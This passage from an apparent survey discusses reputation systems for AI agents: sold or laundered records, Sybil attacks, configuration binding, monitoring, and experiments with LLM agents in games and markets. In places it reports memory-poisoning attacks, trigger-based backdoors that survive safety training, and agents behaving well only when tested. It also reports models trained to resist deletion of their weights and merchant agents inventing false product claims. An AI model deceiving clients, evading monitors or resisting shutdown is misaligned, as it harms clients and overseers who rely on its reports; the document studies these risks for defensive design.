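| 25 | $7.9 | $14.1 | $3.6 |
| 10 | $3.4 | $14.1 | $3.6 |
| None | $0 | $14.1 | $3.6 |

When names are cheap, a market for them is worse than no market, except in about the last ten jobs. But banning sales would not fully solve the problem, because an operator that can manufacture good records can also keep a few spares for itself. Where good records are expensive to build, they should sell for close to their full value, so trading them weakens deterrence only slightly.

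The main argument for non-transferability is therefore screening. A client wants the record to describe whoever now runs the agent, but after a hidden sale it describes the previous operator, whatever the buyer paid. Operators who can't sell their reputation have less reason to protect it as they near retirement, but this is a smaller problem because a deposit that stays at risk after they leave can replace the lost incentive.

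### Hidden and disclosed sales

A market could require operators to disclose sales instead of banning them. If a disclosed sale reset the record to a newcomer's, nobody would pay for the record, and the retiring operator would again have nothing to lose. This is why Tadelis finds that total welfare can fall when clients observe sales.

A market could also keep part of the record after a sale. Dividing the debugger's results by ten, for example, would leave 46 successes and four failures. The score would barely change, from 0.92 to 0.90, but 42 failed checks would then be enough to bring it down to 0.5, compared with 420 before the sale. A careful buyer would lose little, because its own results would soon replace the old ones. A buyer that planned to do bad work while relying on the old record would have much less to gain. This seems better than a full reset, provided that clients also see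 how few results remain.

It is hard to get anyone to disclose a sale. Any discount lowers the price of the record, so the buyer and seller both gain by hiding the sale.

Marvel and Ye explain that American law lets an owner sell a trademark only along with the right to produce the goods it identifies, while an international trade agreement lets owners sell the mark alone. An equivalent of the American rule for agents would let an agent's record move only with its model, instructions, tools and memory. The record would then be a better guide to the agent's behavior on the day of the sale, but the buyer could still replace the model a day later.

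### Selling control of a token that cannot move

A non-transferable token stays in one account on the blockchain, but control of that account can change in several ways. The operator can hand over the private key or sell the company that owns the agent. It can also register the agent from the start under a wrapper account, which is a small program that holds the token and carries out instructions from whoever controls it. The operator can later sell control of the wrapper. Or it can rent out access by letting somebody else do the work and signing the result.

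*AgentValve*, a proposal for limiting agents' payments, uses a registry that records an owner's address for each agent and defines no operation for changing it. But the contract can check only that an instruction came from that address, and anyone who holds the address's key can send one. An owner can therefore give someone else the same control by handing over the key, without changing the registry.

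Community recovery, the remedy Weyl and colleagues proposed for soulbound tokens, discourages the sale of keys but not the sale of a company, because the account still belongs to the same company after the sale. Storing the key in a chip that can't export it would stop the operator from copying the key, but not from selling the machine or giving somebody remote access. A market could refuse to register wrapper accounts, although honest firms use similar arrangements so that no single employee controls an important key.

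These obstacles make sales less common, but they can also lower the price. A buyer who can't rule out that the seller kept a copy of the key will offer less, so an operator willing to take that risk can buy a good record cheaply to replace a ruined one.

A more promising remedy is to keep the original operator's deposit at risk for whatever the identity does, regardless of how control of it changed. The seller would probably raise the price to cover the expected loss of the deposit, but a dishonest buyer would then be paying for that loss in advance.

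Renting is less of a threat than selling, because the owner still suffers if the renter gets caught. If the owner of the reviewing agent rents the agent's name to an outsider for one dishonest job, the owner has an 18% chance of losing $79, so it would charge at least $14. An outsider would pay that only if it could gain more than $14 by cheating. Reputation wouldn't deter the owner itself from cheating for that much, but renting lets the owner profit from far more opportunities to cheat.

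### Starting again for free

An operator doesn't need to buy a replacement name if clients treat newcomers well. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, shows this with a seller whose product works only if the seller makes an effort that costs *e*. Buyers pay 1 for a product they expect to work. If they stop buying forever after one bad product, a seller with a discount factor δ above *e* stays honest. But if the seller can return under a new name for free, it can cheat and start again, so buyers who know this won't pay in the first place.

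Trust becomes possible again if each new name requires an outlay *A*. Cheating then saves *e* now but costs *A* one period later, so honesty is more profitable when *A* is greater than *e* ÷ δ. Cabral suggests advertising as one possible outlay, though only the spending matters, not the content of the ads. Selling at a low price for the first few periods could also serve as the outlay.

For the reviewing agent, skimming saves $14 and only 18% of skimmed reviews are discovered, so *A* has to be about $79. The agent also has to pay it before getting any work. A low introductory price is not enough in this example, because the agent can profit from skimming while it is still a newcomer.

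*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies this problem in a community where many players meet in random pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some players leave over time and new ones arrive. Players occasionally make mistakes, and anyone can take a new name at any time. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players until they have earned a good standing. A player that cheats and then changes its name has to go through this treatment again.

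Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium achieves significantly more cooperation than this one, because nobody can tell an honest newcomer from a cheat under a new name. If the community treated newcomers as well as established members, a cheat would lose nothing by changing names. Honest newcomers are therefore treated worse because names are easy to replace. In a market for agents, a starting score of 0.5 is too generous if operators can re-register for free and many established agents score below it.

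### Inventing the raters

Dues also assume that an agent can't earn its standing by dealing with itself. In *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, Cheng and Friedman (2005) ask which scoring rules can withstand one party creating many identities. They represent a market as a network in which each link shows how much one participant trusts another. A rule is symmetric if it scores participants only by the pattern of links, without treating any of them as special.

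"Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms" (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no useful symmetric rule can resist Sybil attacks. An attacker can create a false identity for every participant in the market and copy all the links between them. Because a symmetric rule scores participants only by their pattern of links, it has to give the attacker's copy of the top-ranked agent the same score as the original. Collecting more ratings or changing the formula doesn't help as long as the rule remains symmetric.

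The solution is to measure trust from a particular starting point, such as the client who is asking. Maximum flow is one such rule. It gives each link a limited capacity and calculates how much trust can flow from the client to the agent. An attacker can add any number of links between its own identities, but all the trust they carry has to arrive through links from outside. Cheng and Friedman give general conditions for such rules, including that making a chain of recommendations longer must never increase the trust it carries.

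Even maximum flow doesn't stop an agent from improving its rank by harming a rival. Suppose a client's flow to agent X is 10 and its flow to agent Y is 12, of which 5 passes through X. If X withdraws its trust in Y, Y falls to 7 and X moves ahead. Counting only the best path to each agent prevents this, because the best path to an agent that ranks above X can't pass through X. But the client then ignores everyone else who vouches for an agent.

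### A limit on what clients can lose

*AgentValve* applies the idea of flow to payments, building on Bazaar, an earlier system for online marketplaces. A client can pay an agent only if enough trust capacity leads from the client to that agent, and each payment reserves capacity along its path. If two honest agents each trust a cheat up to $10 and nobody else does, honest clients can have at most $20 at risk with the cheat and all its false identities at any one time.

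After the job, good feedback from the client releases the reserved capacity and adds the value of the payment to the client's direct trust in the agent. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity, and bad feedback destroys it. If the client gives no feedback before a deadline, the system treats that as neutral feedback.

A new agent gets its first capacity from one of a few participants that the designers assume are honest. It pays a non-refundable fee equal to the capacity, so an agent that wants to accept a first payment of $40 must pay $40. Cheats and honest newcomers pay the same dues, and splitting the money among many identities buys no extra capacity.

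In the tests, adding up to 10,000 false identities did not change the amount at risk. This was expected, because the limit on that amount follows from a proof. Under two simpler rules, which counted good reports or the money behind them, the amount grew in proportion to the number of identities. The tests did not address the harder question of how many honest clients would come to trust a cheat.

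The protection can also block payments between honest agents. One test used a network of 1,055 owners of ERC-8004 agents and counted each past transfer between them as a payment that had satisfied the sender. When each payment could use at most four paths of up to six steps, only 41% of 100 sample payments went through. Another 44% failed because the network had too little capacity for them by any route. In an artificial network with 8,192 members and many more links, 85% went through under the same limits, so the system would probably suit a mature market better than a new one.

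Attackers can also pose as clients and use bad feedback to destroy trust between honest agents. The system limits the damage in proportion to what the attackers have paid honest sellers. With paths of up to six steps, they can destroy at most $5 of capacity for each dollar they have paid. The attack isn't necessarily expensive, since the attackers may receive useful work or a refund.

A more serious problem for code review is that the limit applies only at one moment and can grow over time. Suppose an agent skims every $40 review and clients notice 18% of the time. If satisfied clients give good feedback, the agent gains $40 of capacity after 82% of jobs and loses $40 after the other 18%, so clients trust it more and more. The limit also covers only the payment, while a missed flaw in a payment module could cost much more than $40. And if the agent's owner sells the key, the buyer takes over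 all the trust that others have extended to the agent.

### What honest newcomers pay

Entry fees, deposits and verified operators all make a new identity more expensive, but they burden some honest newcomers more than others. An honest reviewer earns $25 after costs on a $40 job, so it needs just over three jobs to earn back a $79 entry fee. That is trivial for an operator with hundreds of clients, but it could keep out a specialist who gets three jobs a year. Friedman and Resnick also object that entry fees, while allowing a community to trust newcomers, exclude people who would gain little from joining.

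A refundable deposit deters cheating about as well, and honest operators get it back when they leave. They lose only the income the money could have earned, and occasionally pay a wrongful penalty. This makes a deposit the better choice for small jobs unless validators make many mistakes. It still excludes operators who don't have $79 to spare, although a sponsor could lend them the money.

Linking each agent to a verified person or firm addresses whitewashing more directly, because a bad record follows the operator to its next agent. A newcomer has to prove its identity only once and needs little capital. This works well for established companies but less well where anyone can set up a company in an afternoon, because a new identity then costs only as much as another company and another check. Verifying the people behind the company makes evasion harder, but a cheat can still pay someone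 else to act as the owner.

Verification also takes away anonymity, which some honest operators want. Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted body checks each person's identity and issues them exactly one pseudonym per market. The body signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic blind signature, so it can't later connect the name to the person. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to belong to the operator and cover all of its agents, or the operator could still discard agents one at a time.

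Unfair marks on a record do more harm when an operator can't replace its name. If a validator wrongly fails an honest operator or a rival slanders it, the operator can't escape the damage by starting again under a new name. A market that issues such names therefore needs a way to appeal, and should make old failures count for less over time.

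## Whether a record still describes the same agent

A ban on selling reputations keeps a record with the operator that earned it, but the operator can still change the agent behind it. Suppose the code-reviewing agent has passed 460 of 500 checks, and its operator then installs a cheaper model that would pass only 60% of them. The agent keeps its key and its score of 0.92, which under the plain Beta rule would take hundreds of reviews to fall noticeably.

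The operator may not know about the change, because many agents call a model over the internet and the company that runs the model can update it without notice.

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity*, a FAccT conference paper, that agents change too easily for reputation to work. The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. They argue that in both cases a score attaches to a name, while the behaviour behind the name may differ from one occasion to the next.

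### Eight conditions and four features

Hu and colleagues draw on economics, biology and research on software agents to list eight conditions that a reputation system needs. They trace all eight to the human body, which persists, suffers and can't be copied easily.

| Condition | What it means for the code reviewer | What breaks it, according to Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent identity | The same agent is behind the name next month | Replaceable parts, free copying |
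| Continuous behaviour | Past reviews predict later ones | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Repeated dealings | The same agent does the later jobs | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
| Memory | The agent and the market both remember a failure | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Observable conduct | Clients can find out how good the reviews were | Changeable persona, replaceable parts |
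| Sensitivity to penalties | Losing reputation is costly to the agent | Detachable memory, free copying |
| Costly identity | A new name is expensive | Replaceable parts, free copying |
| Social learning | Other agents learn from its punishment | Detachable memory, free copying |

An agent's model, instructions, tools and memory can each change separately. One name may even cover several agents running on different models.

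A few lines of instructions can change an agent's persona, even if the underlying model stays the same. The persona can also drift when nobody has edited anything. Hu and colleagues cite research in which therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster. Models may drift less during code review.

An AI agent's memory is detachable because the model's weights stay fixed while the agent works. Any lasting lesson from a failure has to go into a separate store, which the operator can edit or erase. Outsiders can sometimes write to the store too. An attack called MINJA planted false memories with 98.2% success, using only queries to the agent.

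Copying an agent costs almost nothing, so an operator can delete a punished agent and start an identical one within seconds.

### Three ways to launder a record

Hu and colleagues call the overnight model change config-swap laundering. It misleads clients in the same way as a hidden sale of the name, because the record describes an agent that no longer does the work. Making the record non-transferable doesn't prevent this, since changing the model doesn't transfer the token.

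Whether reputation can deter a change to an agent depends on who made the change. An operator that installs a cheaper model to save $14 a review is skimming on every job, and the threat of losing future work can deter this as it deters other skimming. That threat can't prevent an update that the operator's supplier makes without telling it, so the record's failure in that case is a failure to screen agents rather than to discipline operators.

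A fresh start, or clean-slate laundering, is whitewashing under another name, and the same entry costs and deposits apply.

In fork laundering, someone copies a trusted agent, modifies the copy and runs it under another identity. The copy gains credibility by behaving like the original. Hu and colleagues support this with a 2016 demonstration, from before today's large language models, that outsiders could replicate machine-learning models just by querying them. Copying is easier when an agent is mostly a public model plus a page of instructions, because a thief needs only the instructions.

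A copied agent under a new key has no record, so a client that checks signed histories would treat it as a newcomer, no matter how familiar its reports looked. Fork laundering is therefore a much greater threat to clients who judge agents by style or brand than to clients who look up the record.

### What the identity tests measured

For evidence that agents can't keep a stable identity, Hu and colleagues rely most on Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, who gave an agent running on GPT-4o-mini a name, a role and other characteristics. They then held conversations with it and scored it from 0 to 1 on five measures:

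- Identifiability is the share of fresh copies that describe themselves as specified.
- Continuity is how well the agent recalls information from earlier in a session.
- Consistency is how often it gives matching answers to reworded questions.
- Persistence is how far its account of itself and its goals stays the same between sessions.
- Recovery is how far it returns to its original state after a misleading instruction.

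Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments, which Hu and colleagues treat as direct confirmation of their theory. But consistency was 1 in four of them, and continuity and persistence were each 1 in three. Perrier and Bennett write that the zeros do "not mean a total lack of identity" and that a less strict formula could give a different result. In the experiment where consistency was 0, the planned questions were as easy as naming the capital of France, so the test may have been too strict about what counted as the same answer.

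The agents also had to fill in multi-step plans, and some planned well despite an identifiability of 0. In one experiment, the agent's persistence score was perfect with and without a memory of the previous session, but it planned better without the memory. A reviewing agent that forgets its assigned name could therefore still be good at finding security flaws.

*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that an agent can keep repeating the same account of itself after its commitments and implementation have changed. If so, asking an agent who it is may not reveal the change.

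Hu and colleagues also cite experiments by Douglas and colleagues (2026) on whether a model identifies itself as one running copy, the weights, a persona, or the whole system including tools and memory. By their account, changing what a model identified as altered its behaviour as much as changing its goals did, and models described themselves differently depending on what the interviewer expected.

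*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) provides independent evidence. Hao and Ho trained five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to, such as the model's weights, the running process or its goal, then had them make choices in hypothetical scenarios. The statements contained no preferences or instructions. Versions trained to identify with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than models without this training. But they approved their own shutdown 74% of the time if an identical copy would take over, compared with 18% if the replacement was an unrelated model.

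This shows that a small change in training can alter what a model chooses. It doesn't show that the model's work gets better or worse, which is what a client hiring a code reviewer needs to know. A more useful test would measure how well agents' checked results before each known configuration change predicted their results afterwards.

### Agents that share a model

Agents with different names and operators may run on the same model. Hu and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which found that most of the agents it covered relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Sharing a model creates a risk that is not visible in the agents' separate records.

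Suppose a client has three agents review its payment module, and each agent's record shows that it misses 10% of flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one flaw in a thousand. If they make identical mistakes because they share a model, all three will miss one flaw in ten. Each agent's record would look the same in both cases, because it contains only that agent's successes and failures.

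Even if only half of each agent's misses come from blind spots in the shared model, all three will miss about 5% of flaws, fifty times as many as the client would expect from independent agents. The Agent Index figure shows how concentrated the supply of models is, but not how often agents on the same model fail together. Different instructions and tools may make their mistakes less alike.

Many records can also go out of date at once when agents share a model. If the supplier releases an update that is worse at finding flaws, every reviewer that uses it gets worse, and a client that switches to another highly rated reviewer may get the same model.

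A market could reduce the problem by recording which model each agent runs and which flaws all the agents missed when several reviewed the same code. Clients could then choose reviewers that tend to make different mistakes, even if one has a slightly lower score.

### Penalties without feelings

The weakest of Hu and colleagues' conditions is that an agent must experience losing its reputation as harmful. The threat of a ruined record mainly influences the operator, which would lose income even if the agent felt nothing. The operator can respond by reinstalling the better model, rewriting the instructions or paying for more computing time.

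An operator can also meet most of the other conditions. It outlasts any one version of the agent, remembers past failures, expects to do more jobs and can learn from what happens to its rivals. The market can make new identities costly. The two remaining conditions are that past behaviour predicts later behaviour and that somebody observes it. Both are difficult to meet, as they are for a human consultancy that replaces its staff.

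Hu and colleagues answer the objection that companies have reputations but no bodies by arguing that company reputations work because people bear the consequences, such as shareholders who lose money and executives who face prosecution. But people also bear the consequences when an agent has an operator, so this argument supports keeping a reputation for the operator.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that an agent can itself respond to incentives without being conscious. An agent already looks for another way to reach its goal when a tool fails or becomes expensive. If a penalty makes cheating a worse way to reach that goal, a competent agent should avoid cheating for the same reason. For this to work, the agent must know about the penalty and take it into account, which its operator can arrange through instructions.

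Screening requires even less of the agent. A reviewer with no stable character can still catch 90% of flaws month after month, just as the share of sixes over many rolls of a die is stable even though nobody can predict a single roll. Clients can use the 90% figure as long as the configuration and the kind of work stay roughly the same.

Hu and colleagues' best argument against screening is that an agent may behave well only when it detects a test. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, and safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Checking finished jobs at random gives a market some protection, because the agent can't tell in advance which ones a validator will pick. This works less well if the agent waits for one very valuable job before misbehaving, because its record up to then may be flawless.

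### Long chains and agents without owners

Hu and colleagues accept that penalties can reach the identifiable operators of today's online AI services. They argue that penalising operators will become less useful in two stages, which they call principal erosion. First, as agents hire other agents, the person at the top will take the blame for work they can hardly understand or control. Later, some agents will have no owner, because another agent created them, a blockchain organisation deployed them, or their owner abandoned them while they were still running.

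Reputation is a weaker deterrent to careless work in long chains of subcontractors. Suppose a client hires agent A to review code, A passes the job to B, and B passes it to C. C skims the code, and A loses reputation. If A can trace a failure to B only half the time, and B can trace it to C only half the time, C bears a quarter of the expected penalty. A reputation loss that would deter A from skimming to gain $14 would deter C only if the gain were $3.50 or less. A still has a reason to choose its subcontractors carefully, and signed reports from each agent would help it do so.

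Agents without owners are a harder case. In the model by Gatta and colleagues, such an agent could still have a reason to be honest if it weighs its future income and would be slow to win back business after cheating.

Even an agent that ignores its future income has to pay for computing, so it will eventually stop running if clients leave. This removes bad agents without changing their behaviour. But it works poorly if an agent can steal enough in one job to run for years, or has already made copies that clients don't recognise.

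An agent whose owner is anonymous differs from an agent without an owner, because the anonymous owner still collects the fees and loses them when clients leave. Hu and colleagues point to blockchain agents that control their own wallets, but they give no figures for how common such agents are. The argument about hidden configuration changes already applies to most commercial agents, while the argument about missing owners may apply to them only in the future.

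Reputation does not compensate an injured client, even when the operator is known. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns a national system of agent identities in China, observes that reputation "deters and informs but does not redress". If an attacker exploits a flaw that the reviewer missed, the client needs someone to sue or a deposit to claim, whatever happens to the reviewer's score. Hu and colleagues add that a score can draw attention away from the operator, who could be regulated, to a number nobody is responsible for.

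### Binding a record to a configuration

Hu and colleagues would replace reputation with controls that apply before and during the work. One is configuration binding, which links an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory so that clients can detect a change in any of them.

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash. An operator could publish the hashes of its agent's files without revealing their contents, and then prove at each job that the running agent matches them.

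*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that checks whether an agent is running the code it was registered with. The operator first proves that they are a verified person without revealing their identity publicly. They then register the agent on a blockchain, using a cryptographic commitment to its code (which can be a hash) as its identifier. When the agent takes a job, it produces a zero-knowledge proof that the running code matches the identifier, which the client can check without seeing the code. The agent also checks the owner's biometric data before it will run, which would make it harder to sell control of the agent by handing over a key.

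Lin and colleagues report that clients can verify a proof in milliseconds. But if the registered program calls a model over the internet, the supplier can replace the model without changing the program or its identifier, so the supplier would also have to sign a statement of which model version answered each request. The watermarks in *The Agent Economy* would not reveal a change to the agent's instructions or tools. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a broader combination of fingerprints of the model and its behaviour, a cryptographic identity, and liability rules.

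#### When a change should reset the record

Under the strict rule that Hu and colleagues describe, any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory triggers a new evaluation and resets the reputation. An agent that stores a note after every job would never have a record longer than one job. But if changes to memory didn't reset the reputation, an operator or attacker could use memory to change the agent's behaviour without affecting the record.

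Hu and colleagues call this the granularity problem and leave it open. A hash can't solve it, because it shows that a file has changed but not how much the change matters. With a separate hash for each part, the client could at least tell whether the model or the instructions had changed. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Adding "report no more than two problems" to the instructions could make a security-review agent useless, while a new version of the model might make no difference.

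The market could test the new version on code with planted flaws. If the agent's true success rate is 92%, an estimate from 50 test reviews would usually be within about 7.5 percentage points of it, and one from 400 within about 2.7. At $15 of computing each, 400 reviews would cost $6,000. An honest reviewer that earns $25 a job would need 240 jobs to recover that. That might be reasonable for a yearly change of model, but not for a weekly edit to the instructions.

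Resets also create bad incentives. An operator with an excellent record may put off an upgrade that would improve its reviews, because it would lose the record. An operator with a bad record would welcome a reset and could whitewash its record just by changing a comma.

A better solution is to keep two records. One would cover the current configuration and help clients predict the next review. The other would follow the operator through every change, so an operator could not leave its failures behind by editing a file. After the overnight swap, a client would see an operator with 500 checked jobs and a model with none, and could ask for a deposit or a closer check.

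Keeping separate records for configurations and operators also makes copying useful. If twenty operators run the same configuration and each has 25 checked reviews, clients can judge the configuration on all 500 results. Each operator would still have its own record of honesty.

Operators may also want to undo a change that went badly. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for deployed agents, covers agents whose identity settings persist across conversations and go through controlled updates and rollbacks. If a market kept results for each version, an agent that returned to an earlier version could use that version's results again.

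### Monitoring what the agent does

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions against its declared limits and can stop the agent immediately. If the reviewer tried to send the client's source code to an unknown server, monitoring software could block the transfer, whereas a reputation system could respond only after the theft.

Monitoring can also look for sudden changes in behaviour, even when the agent's registered code stays the same. Suppose the market raises an alarm when a reviewer fails at least four of its last ten checks. An agent with a 92% success rate has a 0.6% chance of triggering the alarm in any ten checks, while the cheaper model with a 60% success rate has a 62% chance. If validators check one job in five, the alarm would probably catch the overnight swap within fifty jobs, even though the Beta score would still be 0.91 after four failures in ten checks.

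This alarm depends on somebody checking the reviews. Software that monitors only the agent's actions can work faster, but it measures quality poorly. It could confirm that the reviewer opened every file without showing whether the reviewer understood them. Hu and colleagues also expect an arms race between behavioural fingerprinting and agents that evade it.

One proposal is to make controls strong enough that trust in agents is unnecessary. That is a sensible aim for forbidden actions that software can recognise and block, but much less realistic for a security review, where the usual failure is that the agent misses a flaw. The client still needs evidence of how well the agent has done similar work before.

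### Companies run by agents

Arbel and colleagues would give the record a more stable owner. Their proposed "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, is a legal entity that identifiable humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name. The human owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could grant limited permissions to other agents. An action taken without the certificate would not legally count as the A-corp's.

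The design addresses two identity problems. Thin identity connects an agent's action to a responsible human, in this case the registered owner. Thick identity groups agents that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on whoever made the decision.

Arbel and colleagues explain thick identity with twins called Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for Betty's misconduct, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is satisfied as long as either one prospers, the law has to punish both. Fifty copies of a reviewing agent might be like the twins in the second case, and then penalizing one copy would deter none of them. Hao and Ho's results suggest that training can influence which case applies.

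In an A-corp, all fifty copies would depend on the same money and computing power, so if one cost the company a large sum in damages, the others would have less to work with. Arbel and colleagues expect AI managers to grant powers only to agents that share their goals, and expect badly managed A-corps to run out of money. The remaining A-corps would then behave like single agents with consistent aims. This is a long-run prediction, and clients could lose a lot of money to badly run A-corps in the meantime.

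An A-corp could keep its reputation when its model changes, much as a law firm keeps its reputation when a partner retires. The company would still have a reason to behave well, because it would still have something to lose. But an A-corp with $500 in assets has little reason to fear a $50,000 claim, so the law would probably have to require minimum capital or insurance. Arbel and colleagues would hold the human owners responsible only for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

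The owner could also sell the A-corp along with its reputation, which would defeat non-transferability. Arbel and colleagues would require a public record of every change of ownership, so clients could at least give earlier results less weight after a sale. That record would not show a change of model inside the company, so clients would still need configuration binding to detect one.

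## Experiments with language-model agents

Hu and colleagues doubt that a ruined reputation can influence an agent that doesn't feel the loss. Several research groups have put language models into games and markets where the models could see, earn or lose a reputation. The results suggest that agents can respond to such a loss, but not that they always do.

The experiments address three questions that are easy to confuse: whether agents use reputation when deciding whom to deal with, whether they behave better when their record is visible to others, and whether any benefit lasts if an agent can drop its name or fake its record.

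### Two early experiments

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, tested a system called RepuNet on 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The agents played three games:

- In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earned 3 points each and two cheats earned 1 each. A cheat paired with a cooperator took 5 and left the cooperator with nothing.
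- In an energy-saving scheme, each agent chose whether to take part, which was inconvenient for the agent but good for the group.
- In an investment game, an investor gave money to a trustee, who doubled it and could then break a promise about how to share it.

With RepuNet, each agent wrote an assessment of its partner after every meeting and gave it a score from −1 to 1. It also assessed its own standing, could gossip about others, and decided whether to stay in contact with the partner. In the comparison condition, agents had memories and formed connections, but did not rate each other or gossip. Each game ran five times, each time until the amount of cooperation settled. The table shows the average share of cooperative choices in the last five rounds.

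| Condition | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings and gossip | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Ratings only | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Gossip only | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The effect was very large, and almost all of it came from agents rating partners they had met. Gossip added only two to four percentage points. About 90% of the gossip in the energy game was positive, so it may have done little to warn agents about cheats.

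The experiment does not separate the effects of screening and discipline, though. Cooperators formed tight groups and cut off agents with low scores, so cooperation may have risen partly because cheats had fewer partners. RepuNet also made agents write about their own reputation after every meeting, and that reminder alone may have changed their behaviour.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied a donor game with three models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Twelve agents started with 10 units each and played twelve rounds. In each round, donors chose how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice. The donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

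After the game, the richest half of the agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations, with five runs for each model.

Only the Claude groups became clearly more generous, and only in three of their five runs. The GPT-4o groups became less generous over time. In the three Claude runs where generosity grew, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Small differences at the start may therefore determine whether cooperation takes hold, though five runs are too few to be sure.

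Vallinder and Hughes also cut the visible history from three steps to one. With the shorter history, cooperation increased less among Claude agents and did not increase at all among Gemini agents. The longer record therefore helped cooperation in two models, but the experiment can't show how much difference having any record made, because no group played without one.

### Gossip between agents that never meet again

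Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, using eight models including o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. Their agents also played a donation game in which no pair met twice, so a recipient could never return the favour. In one condition, only the donor and recipient knew what the donor had done. In the other, the recipient sent everyone a message about it in one of five tones.

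Without gossip, six of the eight models never gave anything. With gossip, the share of donors who gave ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode. For o4-mini, the share rose from zero to 98%. These are averages over five runs, and the reported scores imply that each agent chose whether to give only four times per run.

The models that reason at length before answering also responded to incentives much as the theory predicts. Zhu and colleagues prove that cooperation can last in a game with no fixed end if the discount factor is at least the cost of a gift divided by its value to the recipient. If a gift costs 1 and is worth 5, the threshold is 0.2. The main experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which made cooperation easy to sustain. When the researchers lowered it, cooperation generally fell, especially among the reasoning models. When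 the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to give even with gossip, while some of the chat models kept giving although it was not in their interest.

This is the best evidence here that a public record can constrain an agent's behavior. However, the agents had instructions to pursue their own long-term interest, and an operator would have to give its agent a similar goal to get the same effect.

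When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written messages with a plain 1 or 0, cooperation fell sharply unless they told agents that 1 was good. Even with that explanation, several models cooperated less than they had with the messages.

### Merchants that invent product features

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, found that a falling rating had almost no effect by itself. Their merchants wrote listings for real products and could invent features to win sales. The merchants ran on Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even when they were told to be honest, 63% to 80% of the features they added under competitive pressure were false.

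The marketplace couldn't check the features, so it relied on complaints, some of them mistaken. More complaints meant a lower star rating, which meant fewer sales. Thirty merchants traded for six rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment with thirty different selections from the market. They compared four conditions:

- no penalty for complaints;
- no penalty, plus a general reminder to reflect;
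- a penalty, plus the same general reminder;
- a penalty, plus a note after each fall in the merchant's score, telling it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have hurt them.

The general reminder changed the share of false features by at most four percentage points, and adding the penalty made almost no further difference. For merchants that kept the specific note in memory, the penalty with that note reduced the share by 57 and 62 points for the two open models, and by 17 and 34 points for the two closed ones. Merchants without that memory went back to inventing features whenever their ratings recovered.

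So a merchant could see its rating fall and still not connect the fall with its own lies. This supports Hu and colleagues to some extent, but the remedy was a short note rather than the capacity to suffer. The note's separate effect is less clear, because every merchant that received it also lost reputation. Some of the improvement may have come from the note's wording.

The penalty still protected buyers, because the simulation sent fewer customers to merchants with low ratings. Yang and colleagues calculated the loss of reputation as

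*c* × (1 + λ*r*) × max(0, *D* − τ)

Here *D* is the complaint rate, *r* is the merchant's current reputation, and *c* sets the overall severity. Merchants with complaint rates below the threshold τ, about 0.075, lose no reputation, since so few complaints could be mistakes. With λ at about 3.6, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much for the same complaints as a merchant with zero reputation. The larger penalty is meant to compensate for buyers complaining less about sellers they trust, which the researchers assumed but didn't test.

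Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 96% under the Beta rule and 91% under a flat penalty. Ignoring a normal level of complaints seems sensible wherever validators make mistakes.

### Ratings with and without a deposit

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, while buyers learned it only after paying. A seller earned $4 by honestly selling a high-quality product, but $6 by passing off a low-quality product as a good one.

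In one version of the market, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, sellers could also attach a warrant, a deposit backing a particular claim. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1, and if it was false, the seller forfeited $8 to the buyer. Lying about a warranted product is therefore profitable only if buyers challenge fewer than one false claim in four.

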